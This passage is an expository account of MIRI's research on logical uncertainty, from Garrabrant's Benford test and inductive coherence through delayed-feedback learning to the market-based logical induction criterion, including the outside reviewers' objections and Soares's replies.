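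This condition, like coherence in the limit, applies to an infinite sequence of probabilities. Coherence in the limit concerns the successive probabilities a program gives one sentence. In Garrabrant's approach, which he called *asymptotic logical uncertainty*, the program gives each sentence a single probability within a time limit, and the condition concerns its probabilities for a series of different sentences.

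The overconfident scheme is coherent in the limit but fails the new condition. It assigns a probability of 0.999 to a 7 at every digit it has not reached, so these probabilities do not approach 0.1. The contradictory scheme fails in the same way. But the new condition also applies only in the limit, so a program could give absurd answers to the first billion questions and still meet it.

### The Benford test

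According to *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and Demski visited MIRI in August 2014 and discussed the probability that a very late digit is a 0. Soon afterwards, Garrabrant gave his local discussion group a concrete version of the problem, which he named the Benford test. The group failed to solve it for about six months. In March 2015, Garrabrant found an algorithm that passes the test, though he describes it as "really hacky and ugly".

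Benford's law is the observation that, in many collections of numbers, the digit d comes first with a frequency of log10(1 + 1/d), which is about 30% for 1, 18% for 2 and 5% for 9. Mathematicians have proved that the powers of 3 follow it. A number begins with a 1 when the fractional part of its base-ten logarithm is below log10(2), or about 0.301. The logarithm of 3^k is k × 0.4771…, and as k grows, the fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1. Six of the first twenty powers of 3 begin with a 1, starting with 19,683.

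The test needs powers of 3 that are far too large to compute. Garrabrant and colleagues use arrows to write them:

- 3 ↑ 3 is 3^3, or 27.
- 3 ↑↑ 3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3 ↑↑↑ 3 is a tower of exponents made of 7,625,597,484,987 threes.

Each additional arrow repeats the previous operation. Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know the first digit of the number with three arrows. Its logarithm is log10(3), or 0.4771…, times another enormous tower. Finding the part after the decimal point by multiplying would require more digits of log10(3) than there are digits in that tower.

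To state the test, they list all the sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … in the language of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. A program M receives a number N and outputs a probability M(N) for φ_N. A function T(N) sets how long a "quick" program may run, and M may take somewhat longer, up to a constant times T(N) × N^4 × log T(N). T can grow very fast, but only as fast as a function with some fixed number of arrows. The numbers in the test gain an arrow each time, so they eventually outgrow it. Let s_n be the place on the list of the sentence "the number with n arrows begins with a 1". M passes the *Benford test* if

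lim M(s_n) = log10(2) ≈ 0.30103 as n grows.

Each of these sentences is either true or false, so we can see why 0.301 is the right answer only by looking at many of them. Suppose that 30.1% are true and M always answers q. Its average squared error is 0.301 × (1 − q)² + 0.699 × q². This error is 0.301 if q is 0 and 0.25 if q is 0.5. It reaches its minimum, about 0.210, when q is 0.301.

M could do better only if it could partly separate the true sentences from the false ones. If half of the sentences with an even n were true, but only a tenth of those with an odd n, the overall share of true sentences would be 30%, and always answering 0.3 would give an average error of 0.21. Answering 0.5 when n is even and 0.1 when it is odd would reduce the error to 0.17. So 0.301 is the best answer only if no quick program can find a pattern like this.

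The first version of the test did contain such a pattern. Garrabrant's series of posts *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* began with the Ackermann numbers, the nth of which is n followed by n arrows and another n. When n is a power of 10, the nth Ackermann number is also a power of 10, so it begins with a 1. The right answer for those numbers was therefore 1, and a later post switched to powers of 3 to remove the exception.

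No one has proved that the numbers with arrows follow Benford's law, or that their first digits have no quickly computable pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues assume both, and point out that another fast-growing sequence that follows the law could be used instead.

### What it means for a sequence to have no usable pattern

A program can pass the Benford test by recognising these sentences and printing 0.30103. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a program that finds the right frequency without help for every sequence of this kind, so they had to define which sequences count.

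They start with an infinite set S of sentences, each of which ZFC proves or refutes. A quick program must be able to recognise the members of S, even if deciding whether they are true takes far longer. Now let W be any quick program that picks out some of the sentences in S. K(W) is its length in bits, and r(m, W) is the share of provable sentences among the first m that it picks. S is an *irreducible pattern* with probability p if there is a constant c such that, for every W and every m from 3 up to the number of sentences W picks,

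|r(m, W) − p| < c × K(W) × √(log log m) / √m.

In other words, no quick rule can select a part of S where the frequency of true sentences stays away from p. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, each bit in W adds about 0.015 to the permitted deviation after 10,000 sentences and 0.0016 after a million. The imaginary sequence in which half the even cases are true breaks this condition, because the rule "pick the even cases" is short and the frequency among those cases stays at 0.5 while the permitted deviation from 0.3 shrinks toward zero.

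The bound comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the share of heads in a long run of coin tosses strays from its expected value. A bound that shrank any faster would exclude sequences of real coin tosses. The bound is looser for longer programs because there are so many of them that some will pick out a lopsided selection by luck.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if independent tosses of a biased coin decided which sentences were provable, the result would be an irreducible pattern with probability 1. There are fewer than 4^L programs with at least L but fewer than 2L bits. For any ε > 0, if c is large enough, each of them has probability at most ε^L of breaking the bound. The probability that any of them breaks it is then at most (4ε)^L, and the sum of these over L = 1, 2, 4, 8, … is close to 0 when ε is small.

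M passes the *generalised Benford test* if, for every irreducible pattern, M(N) approaches the pattern's probability as N runs through its members. The test also covers some ordinary deduction. If ψ is a theorem, putting "not not" in front of it once, twice, three times and so on produces only theorems. These sentences form an irreducible pattern with probability 1, so M must approach certainty about them to pass.

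### A search for the right reference class

To judge how likely a house is to burn down, an insurer looks at the record of similar houses, which statisticians call a reference class. The difficulty is to decide which houses count as similar. The algorithm that Garrabrant found in March 2015 does this for sentences. Given N, it goes through the following steps:

1. Find all programs shorter than log N bits that accept N within time T(N). Each one defines a class to which φ_N belongs.
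2. For every pair of these programs, X and Y, go through the sentences that belong to both classes and search for a proof or refutation of each for time T(N). Stop at the first sentence that the search does not settle. Let Q be the number settled, and F the share of these that are provable.
3. For each possible answer P (0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1), give the pair a penalty equal to the larger of K(X) and |F − P| × √Q / (K(Y) × √(log log Q)).
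4. Output the P that does best in a game where a challenger chooses Y to make the penalty large, and a defender then chooses X to make it small.

X defines the reference class, and Y tests for a subclass with a different frequency. The penalty for a probability P is the larger of two quantities: the length of X, the program that describes the class, and a measure of how poorly the class's record fits P. Suppose X has 40 bits, Y has 20, and 30% of the settled sentences are provable. P = 0.3 gets a penalty of 40, from the length of X alone. With 10,000 settled sentences, P = 0.5 also gets 40, because its second quantity is only 0.7. With 100 million, that quantity is about 59, so P = 0.5 gets a higher penalty than P = 0.3.

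The explanation of why the algorithm passes the generalised test starts with an irreducible pattern S with probability p, and a program Z that recognises the members of S.

If P is as close to p as the available fractions allow, the defender can always answer with X = Z. The definition limits how far any subclass of S can deviate from p, so the penalty stays below some constant C whatever the challenger does.

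If P is wrong by at least some amount ε, the challenger chooses Y = Z. Whatever class the defender then proposes, the sentences it shares with Z all belong to S, so their frequency approaches p. The gap between F and P does not shrink below ε, while √Q keeps growing. Because only finitely many X are shorter than C bits, the penalty eventually exceeds C for all of them. Any longer X has a penalty of at least C because of its length. From some point on, the algorithm's answers therefore stay within ε of p.

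The proof does not establish when that point comes. The algorithm tries up to N^4 combinations of P, X, Y and a sentence, which is 10^12 when N is 1,000, and it simulates programs for each. It also needs settled examples to learn from. A real computer could check two of the Benford sentences, those for 27 and 7,625,597,484,987, and both are false. Garrabrant and colleagues present the algorithm only to show that a program can have the property.

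### Why imitating Solomonoff induction fails

A more obvious approach adapts Solomonoff's method of predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a version in which the predictor draws random programs, with short ones more likely, until one quickly reproduces all the answers known so far. It then uses that program to guess the next answer. The programs can make random choices, so one that outputs 1 about 30% of the time expresses a probability of 30%.

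Garrabrant says this method passes a weak version of the test, in which only the Benford sentences count. It also seemed likely to pass the full test, in which the Benford sentences are scattered among all other sentences. Suppose a program handles the other sentences well but gives poor probabilities for the Benford sentences. Adding an instruction to output 1 with probability 0.301 on the Benford sentences makes the program only slightly longer, and the advantage of adding it grows without limit as more answers become known.

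The trouble is that the method favours programs that get the whole list of answers right, and a program can improve its chances of that by tying its later guesses to its earlier ones. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* gives an example in which this leads to wrong probabilities. Let f(n) be a bit that takes 2^n steps to compute and, to any faster program, looks like a coin that comes up 1 with probability 1/3. The predictor has n² steps for the nth answer. Two of the answers are:

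- Answer 7 is 1 if exactly one of f(7) and f(1000) is 1, and otherwise 0.
- Answer 1000 is f(1000).

When the predictor reaches answer 7, it has 49 steps and can compute neither bit, since f(7) takes 128 steps. The right probability of a 1 is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. By answer 1000 it has a million steps, which is enough for f(7) but far too few for f(1000). The right probability is then 1/3.

If f(7) is 0, answers 7 and 1000 are the same bit, whose value is unknown to the predictor. A program that guesses with the right probability each time gets both right with probability 4/9 × 1/3, or 15%, if the bit is 1, and 5/9 × 2/3, or 37%, if it is 0. A program that repeats its earlier guess gets both right with probability 44% if the bit is 1 and 56% if it is 0, so it is more likely to survive in either case. But it outputs 1 at place 1000 with probability 4/9 instead of 1/3. If f(7) is 1, the successful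 programs reverse their earlier guess and output 1 with probability 5/9.

The program made the earlier guess without any information about f(1000), so that guess should not affect the later one. The same situation recurs at places 10,000, 100,000 and so on, each paired with a different early answer. The share of the draws that goes to programs that stick to 1/3 shrinks a little each time and goes to 0.

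This shows that the method fails on a specially built list of questions. Garrabrant expected it to fail on the list of all sentences too, but said in the comments that he had no proof. He also believed the example could be extended to an impossibility result for any method that scores programs on all their answers together and samples them by score and complexity. The search for reference classes avoids the problem because it compares P with the actual answers and does not use any program's earlier guesses.

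### What the Benford algorithm gives up

Garrabrant and colleagues say the main drawback of their algorithm is that, unlike Demski's prior, it is not designed to satisfy the probability axioms in the limit. If we take a sentence that ZFC neither proves nor refutes and keep adding "not not" to the front, the algorithm's probabilities for the resulting sentences may never converge. Garrabrant and colleagues left open whether a single program could pass the generalised test and also converge to a coherent distribution.

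The test enforces some consistency indirectly. The negations of the Benford sentences presumably form an irreducible pattern with probability 0.699, so the sum of the algorithm's probabilities for a sentence and its negation should approach 1. But if two contradictory sentences belong to no such pattern, the test does not limit the sum of their probabilities. Demski's prior, by contrast, is coherent but does not reliably learn frequencies.

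### Learning from answers that arrive late

By November 2015 Garrabrant had a much cleaner algorithm, based on what machine learning researchers call sleeping experts. *Subsequence Induction Draft* describes a method of this kind, which averages the predictions of many programs and gives more weight to those that have done well. If a program makes no prediction, the method acts as if it had predicted the current average, so its weight relative to that average does not change. The method therefore judges a program that specialises in Benford sentences on those sentences alone, and the program cannot gain weight by tying its answers to unrelated sentences.

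This method needs the answer to each question before the next question arrives. *Bounded Solomonoff Induction Three Difficulty Settings* calls that assumption unrealistic and describes two harder cases. In the first, every answer arrives eventually, but possibly after a long delay, as is normal for questions about large computations. In the second, some answers never arrive.

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies the problem of delayed answers. In its example, a learner has to predict where a ball will end up in a large environment, but the physics simulator can run small environments and not large ones. The learner could practise by watching small simulations and predicting medium-sized ones, then watch medium-sized ones and predict large ones. It keeps getting answers, but the delay between each prediction and its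 answer keeps growing.

In their model, a random process produces the outcomes, so each question has a well-defined right probability. The learner can consult a list of forecasters, each of which may skip some questions. The usual measure of success in this field is regret, the learner's total error minus that of the best forecaster on the list. A learner does well if its average regret per question goes to 0.

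A series of coin tosses shows why this measure fails when delays are long. The learner has to predict the first coin once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times and so on, and finds out how a coin landed only after making all the predictions about it. The coins are fair, so the right forecast is always 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25 per prediction. The first seven coins require 1,111,111 predictions, a million of them about the seventh. If the seventh coin lands heads, a gambler who always predicts heads with certainty has a total error of at most 111,111, even if all the earlier coins landed tails. The correct forecaster's total is about 277,778.

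So one lucky toss cancels the gambler's whole bad record. If the list also includes a gambler who always predicts tails, one of the two gets this advantage at every coin. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no learner's average regret can then go to 0, even if the learner always gives the right probability. Giving less weight to later predictions solves the problem for these coins, but fails if the number of predictions per coin grows faster.

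Their algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on selected predictions, each made after the outcome of the previous one was known. In the example, this leaves at most one prediction per coin. Over a hundred coins, a gambler can expect a total error of about 50, against 25 for the correct forecaster, and can no longer make up the difference by winning a million correlated bets at once. EvOp follows the forecaster that does best in its worst comparison with any other, after a small penalty for forecasters further down the list.

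The main theorem applies when some forecaster on the list is optimal for a series of questions, meaning that it minimises the expected error given everything observed so far. If the answers all arrive eventually, the difference between EvOp's error and that forecaster's goes to 0. The Benford algorithm could learn only that a class of sentences is true with a fixed frequency. EvOp can also learn from a forecaster whose probabilities vary from question to question, and the outcomes can be quantities such as the position of a ball. MIRI describes the problem in the Benford paper as a limited early version of this one.

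Convergence is extremely slow because so few predictions count. The hundredth coin appears only after about 10^98 predictions, so EvOp can't make a hundredth comparison before then. Garrabrant and colleagues write that calling their bounds on the speed of convergence weak "is an understatement". The theorem also gives no guarantee if none of the forecasters on the list is optimal, even if all of them are good.

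Computations are not random, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. The proof should carry over to sequences that no forecaster on the list can tell apart from random ones, but Garrabrant and colleagues knew of no satisfactory definition of such sequences for forecasters with limited time. The existing theory of randomness is too strict because it requires a sequence to pass every computable test. Such a sequence has no computable pattern, so the best forecast is always 50%.

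Accuracy on each series of questions also doesn't make the answers consistent with each other. A good reasoner's probabilities for "this computation halts and outputs 1" and "this computation fails to halt or outputs something else" should add up to about 1. Garrabrant and colleagues saw no reason to expect EvOp's probabilities to do so.

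## How can beliefs respect logical relations before the computations are run?

Suppose a program f takes a number n and either outputs 0, outputs 1 or never stops. Someone who has read f may not know what it does with the input 50, but they can still see that "f(50) = 0" and "f(50) = 1" exclude each other. Their probabilities for the two should therefore add up to at most 1, even before they know whether either is true. EvOp doesn't guarantee that the probabilities it assigns will stay within this limit.

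Garrabrant and colleagues use this example in *Inductive Coherence* to introduce a standard for an approximation scheme's intermediate estimates. They first called it uniform coherence and later renamed it *inductive coherence*. Garrabrant proposed a definition in August 2015, in the series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, and replaced it with a better one about two weeks later. Nobody knew then whether any program could meet the standard. A later post in the series proved that one can, and credited the proof mainly to Benja Fallenstein.

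### The definition

A sequence of sentences is *quickly computable* if a program can list its members in order and reach the nth within a number of steps polynomial in n, such as n² or 10n³. An example is the sequence whose nth member is "the 10^n-th digit of pi is a 7". To write the nth sentence, a program only has to print a 1 followed by n zeros and a few fixed words, but every known way of finding the digit takes at least about 10^n steps.

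Let T be a base theory such as PA, ⊥ a fixed contradiction such as "0 = 1", and M_n(φ) the estimate that an approximation scheme M gives φ at stage n. M is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

1. *Contradictions.* The estimates for ⊥ approach 0: lim M_n(⊥) = 0.
2. *Chains.* If φ_1, φ_2, … is quickly computable and T proves "φ_n implies φ_(n+1)" for every n, then lim M_n(φ_n) exists.
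3. *Partitions.* If three sequences are quickly computable and T proves, for every n, that exactly one of φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n is true, then lim [M_n(φ_n) + M_n(ψ_n) + M_n(χ_n)] = 1.

T only has to prove each instance separately, and there is no limit on how fast the proofs can lengthen. The sentence changes with the stage, so a scheme that gives arbitrary estimates until it finds a proof will fail if the proofs grow fast enough.

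For the program f, let χ_n be the sentence "f(n) is neither 0 nor 1". PA proves that exactly one of "f(n) = 0", "f(n) = 1" and χ_n is true, even if it can't prove which. At late stages, the estimates for these three sentences must therefore add up to nearly 1. None of the estimates is negative, so those for "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1" add up to at most about 1.

The August 2015 definition, in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, doesn't limit how long a program can take to list the sentences in a sequence. It tests the scheme at time t on the sentence the program has most recently finished listing, so the scheme gets more time when the sentences take longer to list. The 2016 paper limits the program to polynomial time.

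### What follows from the three conditions

If a program quickly lists sentences φ_1, φ_2, … that are all theorems of T, then M_n(φ_n) approaches 1. Exactly one of φ_n, ⊥ and ⊥ is true, because φ_n is a theorem and ⊥ is false, so by the partition condition M_n(φ_n) + 2M_n(⊥) approaches 1. Since M_n(⊥) approaches 0, M_n(φ_n) must approach 1.

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues prove the same result for a later algorithm. Their example is a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Running the program on any one input proves the claim for that input. The algorithm's estimate for "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2" must approach 1 as n grows, however long the runs become. They compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof. After checking enough of them, Hardy could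 believe the next one before he could prove it.

Another example is the list "PA has no proof of a contradiction of length n or less". If PA is consistent, every sentence on the list is a theorem, so the estimates approach 1. The estimate for the single sentence "PA is consistent" can still stay below 1, because PA does not prove it. The scheme therefore need not become certain of every true sentence, although a reader of the first definition concluded that it must.

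Now suppose that φ_n and ψ_n are equivalent, and that T proves this for every n. They could be claims that two different programs for computing pi both print a 7 at the 10^n-th place. If both sequences are quickly computable, M_n(φ_n) − M_n(ψ_n) approaches 0. The proof uses the partition condition twice:

- Exactly one of φ_n, "not φ_n" and ⊥ is true, so M_n(φ_n) + M_n(not φ_n) + M_n(⊥) approaches 1.
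- Exactly one of ψ_n, "not φ_n" and ⊥ is true, so M_n(ψ_n) + M_n(not φ_n) + M_n(⊥) approaches 1.

Subtracting one sum from the other leaves M_n(φ_n) − M_n(ψ_n), which must approach 0.

The partition condition applies to three sentences, but it implies the same result for longer lists. If exactly one of A, B, C and D is true, the estimates for A, B and "C or D" add up to nearly 1, and so do those for C, D and "neither C nor D". The estimates for "C or D" and "neither C nor D" also add up to nearly 1. Adding the first two sums and subtracting the last gives A + B + C + D ≈ 1. Repeating this step shows that the estimates for the ten possible values of the 10^n-th digit of pi must add up to nearly 1, so the contradictory scheme, which gave 99.9% to both 7 and 3, violates the condition.

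An outside reviewer for Open Philanthropy agreed that the estimates for a fixed sentence should converge, but saw no reason to care about the chain condition, which concerns sequences in which each sentence implies the next. One answer is that the condition handles infinite lists of mutually exclusive sentences, such as "the first run of a hundred sevens in pi starts at place n". The estimate for the nth sentence, φ_n, should approach 0.

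To prove this, let ψ_n be "one of φ_1 to φ_n is true". Each ψ_n implies the next, so M_n(ψ_n) approaches some number p, and M_n(not ψ_n) approaches 1 − p. Applying the chain condition to a sequence that alternates between ψ_(n−1) and ψ_n shows that M_n(ψ_(n−1)) also approaches p. Exactly one of ψ_(n−1), φ_n and "not ψ_n" is true, so M_n(φ_n) approaches 1 − p − (1 − p) = 0. Without the chain condition, a scheme could assign high probability at stage n to the run starting at place n, and then move all that probability one place further at the next stage.

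Every inductively coherent scheme is coherent in the limit. A sequence that repeats one sentence φ forever is quickly computable, and φ implies itself, so by the chain condition M_n(φ) converges to some P(φ). If φ is a theorem, P(φ) is 1. If T proves that A and B are not both true, then exactly one of A, B and "neither" is true, and exactly one of "A or B", "neither" and ⊥ is true. Therefore P(A) + P(B) and P(A or B) both equal 1 − P(neither), so P satisfies the two rules for coherence.

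### Drawing programs instead of sentences

To show that a scheme can meet the standard, Garrabrant and colleagues modified Demski's prior, which builds a complete theory from random sentences. Their version uses random programs:

1. Start with the theory T.
2. Feed random bits to a universal computer, which treats them as a program and its input. Read the output as a list of sentences, which may be infinite.
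3. Keep the whole list if it is consistent with everything kept so far, and otherwise discard it.
4. Go back to step 2, and continue forever.

The result is a complete theory with probability 1, so the probability P*(φ) that it contains φ defines a coherent distribution. If φ is consistent with T and a program of L bits prints only φ, that program comes up first with probability 2^−L, so P*(φ) is at least 2^−L.

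One short program can list PA's infinitely many axioms, so a single draw can add them all at once. If that program has 1,000 bits, PA gets a probability of at least 2^−1000 even when the process starts from pure logic. Because this probability is positive, we can condition on PA. The later post *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* describes the key advance over Demski's prior as the ability to give some infinite lists of sentences a positive probability.

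No program can carry out step 3 exactly, so the approximation scheme, M*, uses a limited check. Stage n starts with the first n axioms of T and draws about 2^n strings of 2^n random bits each. It runs the universal computer on each string for 2^n steps and goes through the resulting lists in order, keeping each sentence that passes the check. M*_n(φ) is the probability that this procedure keeps φ.

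At stage n, the check rejects a set of sentences if a proof of length 2^n or less derives a contradiction from it. It also rejects the set if, for some sentence φ, it would reject both the set with φ added and the set with "not φ" added. It applies this second rule to every subset as well. At stage 10, the limit on proof length is 1,024. Suppose a proof of length 800 derives a contradiction after φ is added, and a proof of length 700 derives one after "not φ" is added. Together they show that the original set was inconsistent, but the combined proof has a length of about 1,500, which is too long for a direct search. The second rule still rejects the set, because each of the two shorter proofs is within the limit.

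Because of this rule, a run that draws both φ and "not φ" separately keeps exactly one of them. It can't keep both, since they directly contradict each other. It can't reject both either. Suppose the check rejects φ and later rejects "not φ". The set has only grown in the meantime, so the check would still reject φ. The rule would then require the check to reject the set itself, which it had already accepted.

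### Why the approximation meets the standard

Suppose a program W quickly lists theorems φ_1, φ_2, … and is 20 bits long, so each draw has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing it. Stage 23 makes about 8.4 million draws, so W is among them with probability 99.97%. Stage n runs W for 2^n steps, which is enough to reach φ_n when n is large.

Only earlier lists that contradict W's theorems can stop the procedure from accepting W's list. Such lists contradict T, and a proof of some fixed length shows this. Later stages search through longer proofs and use more of T's axioms, so from some stage on, the check removes the contradiction before the procedure reaches W. The procedure then accepts W's list, including φ_n, even if the shortest proof of φ_n is far too long for stage n to find.

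Partitions work similarly. One program can list the sentences "exactly one of φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n is true", which are all theorems, so late stages nearly always include the nth of them. They also nearly always draw φ_n, ψ_n, χ_n and their negations separately. A program that prints only φ_n needs a fixed number of bits plus about 2 log₂ n bits to specify n, so each draw produces it with probability of about a constant times 1/n². At n = 100 that is a constant times 1 in 10,000, and the stage makes about 10^30 draws. For each of the three sentences, the procedure therefore keeps either the sentence or its negation. Because the check finds short contradictions, the procedure keeps exactly one of the three unnegated, so their probabilities add up to nearly 1.

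Each completion either makes every φ_n in a chain false or makes them all true from some place on. Each possible starting place has its own program that lists the right pattern, and late stages almost always accept the program that fits the completion they are approaching. The estimates for φ_n therefore approach the probability that the chain eventually becomes true.

Demski's process can't do the same by drawing the sentence "everything W lists is true", as *Why the Modified Demski Prior Is Better than the Original* explains. The process might first draw "not everything W lists is true", which can be consistent even if every sentence on the list is a theorem. For example, if W lists "PA has no proof of a contradiction of length n or less" for each n, the denial amounts to "PA is inconsistent", which PA cannot refute. The process must then reject "everything W lists is true".

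When the process draws programs, a list containing that denial doesn't exclude W, because a contradiction would use only finitely many of W's sentences, and no finite number of them contradicts the denial. The resulting theory contains all of W's theorems and the claim that W lists something false at one of the extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones. Both processes give each of the theorems probability 1 in the end, but drawing programs lets the approximation accept a theorem before it finds a proof.

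The construction thus still samples complete theories, and P* assigns probability 1 to the true 10^100th digit of pi, as every coherent distribution over PA does. Uncertainty about the digit exists only in the unfinished estimates M*_n. Demski hoped that such intermediate estimates would be sensible, and inductive coherence makes part of that hope a requirement. Its definition doesn't mention complete theories.

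### How long a stage takes

M* gives exact probabilities, so calculating them directly means going through every possible set of random strings. Stage 3 uses eight strings of eight bits, so it has 2^64 possible sets, or about 1.8 × 10^19. Stage 10 has more than 10^300,000. The outside reviewer also complained that the running time is doubly exponential in n, and guessed that any inductively coherent scheme would be about as slow.

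Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the definition concerns the stage at which a scheme's estimates begin to fit a pattern, and that a single stage may take exponential time or worse. The estimates therefore come before the computation only in a limited sense. Calculating the 10^n-th digit of pi takes far less time than stage n of M*, so anyone who could carry out the stage could calculate the digit instead. M* saves time only on sequences of computations whose running time grows much faster, such as those in which the nth computation takes 3 ↑↑ n steps.

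### No guarantee of 10%

The conditions make the estimates for the ten possible digits add up to nearly 1, but they allow almost all of that total to go to 7. Garrabrant and colleagues imagined a series of computations that output 1 on a tenth of their inputs. They supposed that no polynomial-time method predicts the outputs with a lower average squared error than always answering 0.1. A good reasoner's estimates should then approach 0.1, but the researchers saw no reason to expect this of an inductively coherent scheme's estimates.

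*A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* sketches how the program-drawing prior might get frequencies wrong. Suppose a coin lands heads 30% of the time, and the process has added the first hundred results, thirty of them heads, to its axioms. A program that guesses every result, choosing heads 30% of the time, matches all hundred with probability 0.3^30 × 0.7^70, or about 3 × 10^−27. A program that makes no guesses about the first hundred tosses and starts with the next one can't have been wrong yet. Its probability is lower only by a factor of roughly 10,000, because it has to specify where to start. Such programs come to dominate the prediction, although the earlier results don't inform their guesses. The sketch falls short of a full proof because it leaves out programs that guess only some of the results.

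A follow-up, *Modified Demski Prior Problem*, corrects part of the argument. If the reasoner conditions on the results instead of adding them as axioms, the late starters lose their advantage, because other programs must correctly guess the hundred results the late starters skipped. The correction helps with real coins, but results about the digits of pi already follow from PA's axioms. Cases of this kind originally prompted the objection, so the doubt about computations remains.

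### The reviews and Soares's replies

Before the reviews arrived, Soares gave a 60% chance that an outside reviewer's response would be lukewarm. Neither of the two reviewers was much impressed, though one thought the mathematics appeared correct and the other thought the approach was logically defensible.

The second outside reviewer asked for concrete, natural examples in which the algorithm gives sensible probabilities and earlier constructions do not. Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness and offered PA as one. The new prior gives PA positive probability, while he said that Demski's prior and a simple use of Solomonoff's method do not. This only partly answers the request, because PA is a theory and the reviewer was interested in claims such as the one about the 10^100th digit. The paper's construction also starts with T, so if T is PA, PA's axioms have probability 1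 from the beginning.

The same reviewer objected to algorithms that go through all proofs, because the number of proofs would become enormous before any reasonable probabilities appeared. Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. Existing theories of ideal induction are uncomputable, so to him "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable", which was progress. That is a fair reply to a complaint about speed, but Demski's approximation was already computable in the same sense. The new scheme adds a guarantee about its unfinished estimates, but the guarantee doesn't cover how many stages they take to become good.

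One of Open Philanthropy's advisers pointed out that the criterion allows a scheme to assign certainty to something it has not proved, as long as more computing would correct the mistake, so it gives little assurance about a system that computes for a fixed time and then acts. The adviser thought studying a real system would lead to stronger results and suggested the Go-playing program AlphaGo. If AlphaGo can win from one position, it should also rate any other position as winning if it can reach the first from there in one move. Soares agreed that work on real systems was worthwhile but expected the machine-learning community to do it anyway. He said MIRI aimed to use simple mathematical models to fill the most basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning.

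Soares found neither *Inductive Coherence* nor the paper on delayed answers especially compelling on its own. He was more interested in how badly their methods fit together, since the simple ways of respecting logical relations did not help with learning frequencies, and vice versa. When MIRI announced the two papers in April 2016, it left open whether one algorithm could do both.

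## What role do complete theories keep in logical induction?

By May 2015 Garrabrant had two algorithms. One passed the Benford test, but he noticed that its probability for a single sentence might never converge. The other, Demski's prior, converged to a coherent distribution but did not reliably learn frequencies. In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant recalls adjusting the framework of the Benford test so that both algorithms fitted it. He then set out to find one algorithm that would both pass the Benford test and converge to a coherent distribution, which took about ten months.

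The simple methods were hard to combine because they check different things. Demski's process checks consistency, but a list of guesses about distant digits of pi can get the frequencies badly wrong without any contradiction that a short search would find. The search for reference classes checks track records, one class at a time. The sentences A, B and "A or B" may fall into three classes with different records, and the search never compares the three answers.

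Averaging the predictions of many experts does not solve this either. Suppose one expert is a program that detects that the current probabilities of A and "not A" add up to only 0.8, but cannot determine which of the two is true. This information would improve the average, but the program has no prediction of its own to contribute. In the method that finally worked, Garrabrant and colleagues gave the experts access to the current probabilities and let them bet against those probabilities, so an expert can contribute without making a prediction.

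### Two ways to beat a bad market

In February 2016, Garrabrant had the key idea of treating each day's probabilities as prices at which anyone may bet. A gambler who has a limited stake, sees the prices and chooses when to bet should not be able to win without limit. He realised that the Benford test and coherence in the limit were both special cases of this requirement, because a market that fails either one lets some gambler win without limit.

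A market might always price "this digit is a 7" at 50 cents for digits of pi it has not reached, where a winning ticket pays $1. If one digit in ten is a 7, someone who sells a ticket on each of a hundred digits collects $50 and pays out about $10, for an average gain of 40 cents a ticket. Because the answers arrive late, a careful seller keeps only about one ticket outstanding and waits for its digit before selling the next. The waits keep getting longer, but the gains still add up without limit.

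Suppose A and "not A" together cost 80 cents. Exactly one of them is true, so a gambler who buys both pays 80 cents for something worth $1 and gains 20 cents. The gambler doesn't need to know what A is about or wait for anyone to prove or disprove it. If the two prices add up to more than $1, the gambler sells both instead.

A third gambler profits if the price of a single sentence never settles. If the price keeps falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, the gambler buys at the low price, sells at the high one and gains at least 20 cents a share each time. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this gambler must limit its holdings. If it bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 and so on, its possible losses would have no limit.

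### The logical induction criterion

In the formal version, a share of a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A *market* is a computable sequence P_1, P_2, … in which P_n gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1 on day n. If P_n(φ) is 50%, anyone may buy shares of φ from the reasoner, or sell them to it, for 50 cents each on day n (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*).

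Proved facts come from a *deductive process*, a program that releases a growing list of sentences. D_n is the finite list it has released by day n. For PA, D_n could contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

Garrabrant and colleagues use *worlds* to value shares before the process settles them. A world marks every sentence true or false, and it is plausible on day n if it handles "and", "or" and "not" correctly and makes everything in D_n true. On an early day, the pi program prints a 3 in some plausible worlds and a 7 in others. In some plausible worlds it prints both, until the process reveals that the program prints only one digit. This gives a precise meaning to the impossible possibilities that Soares and Fallenstein had asked about in 2015.

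As the process releases more theorems, it rules out more worlds. The worlds that remain plausible on every day are exactly the completions of PA. The definition therefore already uses complete theories, as the worlds that determine what a share is worth in the long run.

A *trader*'s strategy for each day specifies how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell. These amounts must depend continuously on the prices up to and including that day's. A trader is efficient if a program can write out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible net worths, across all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, are bounded below but not above.

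For example, suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the process releases the theorem on day 100, the trader has risked less than $50 by then. From that day on, it gains 50 cents a day with no risk, so it exploits the market.

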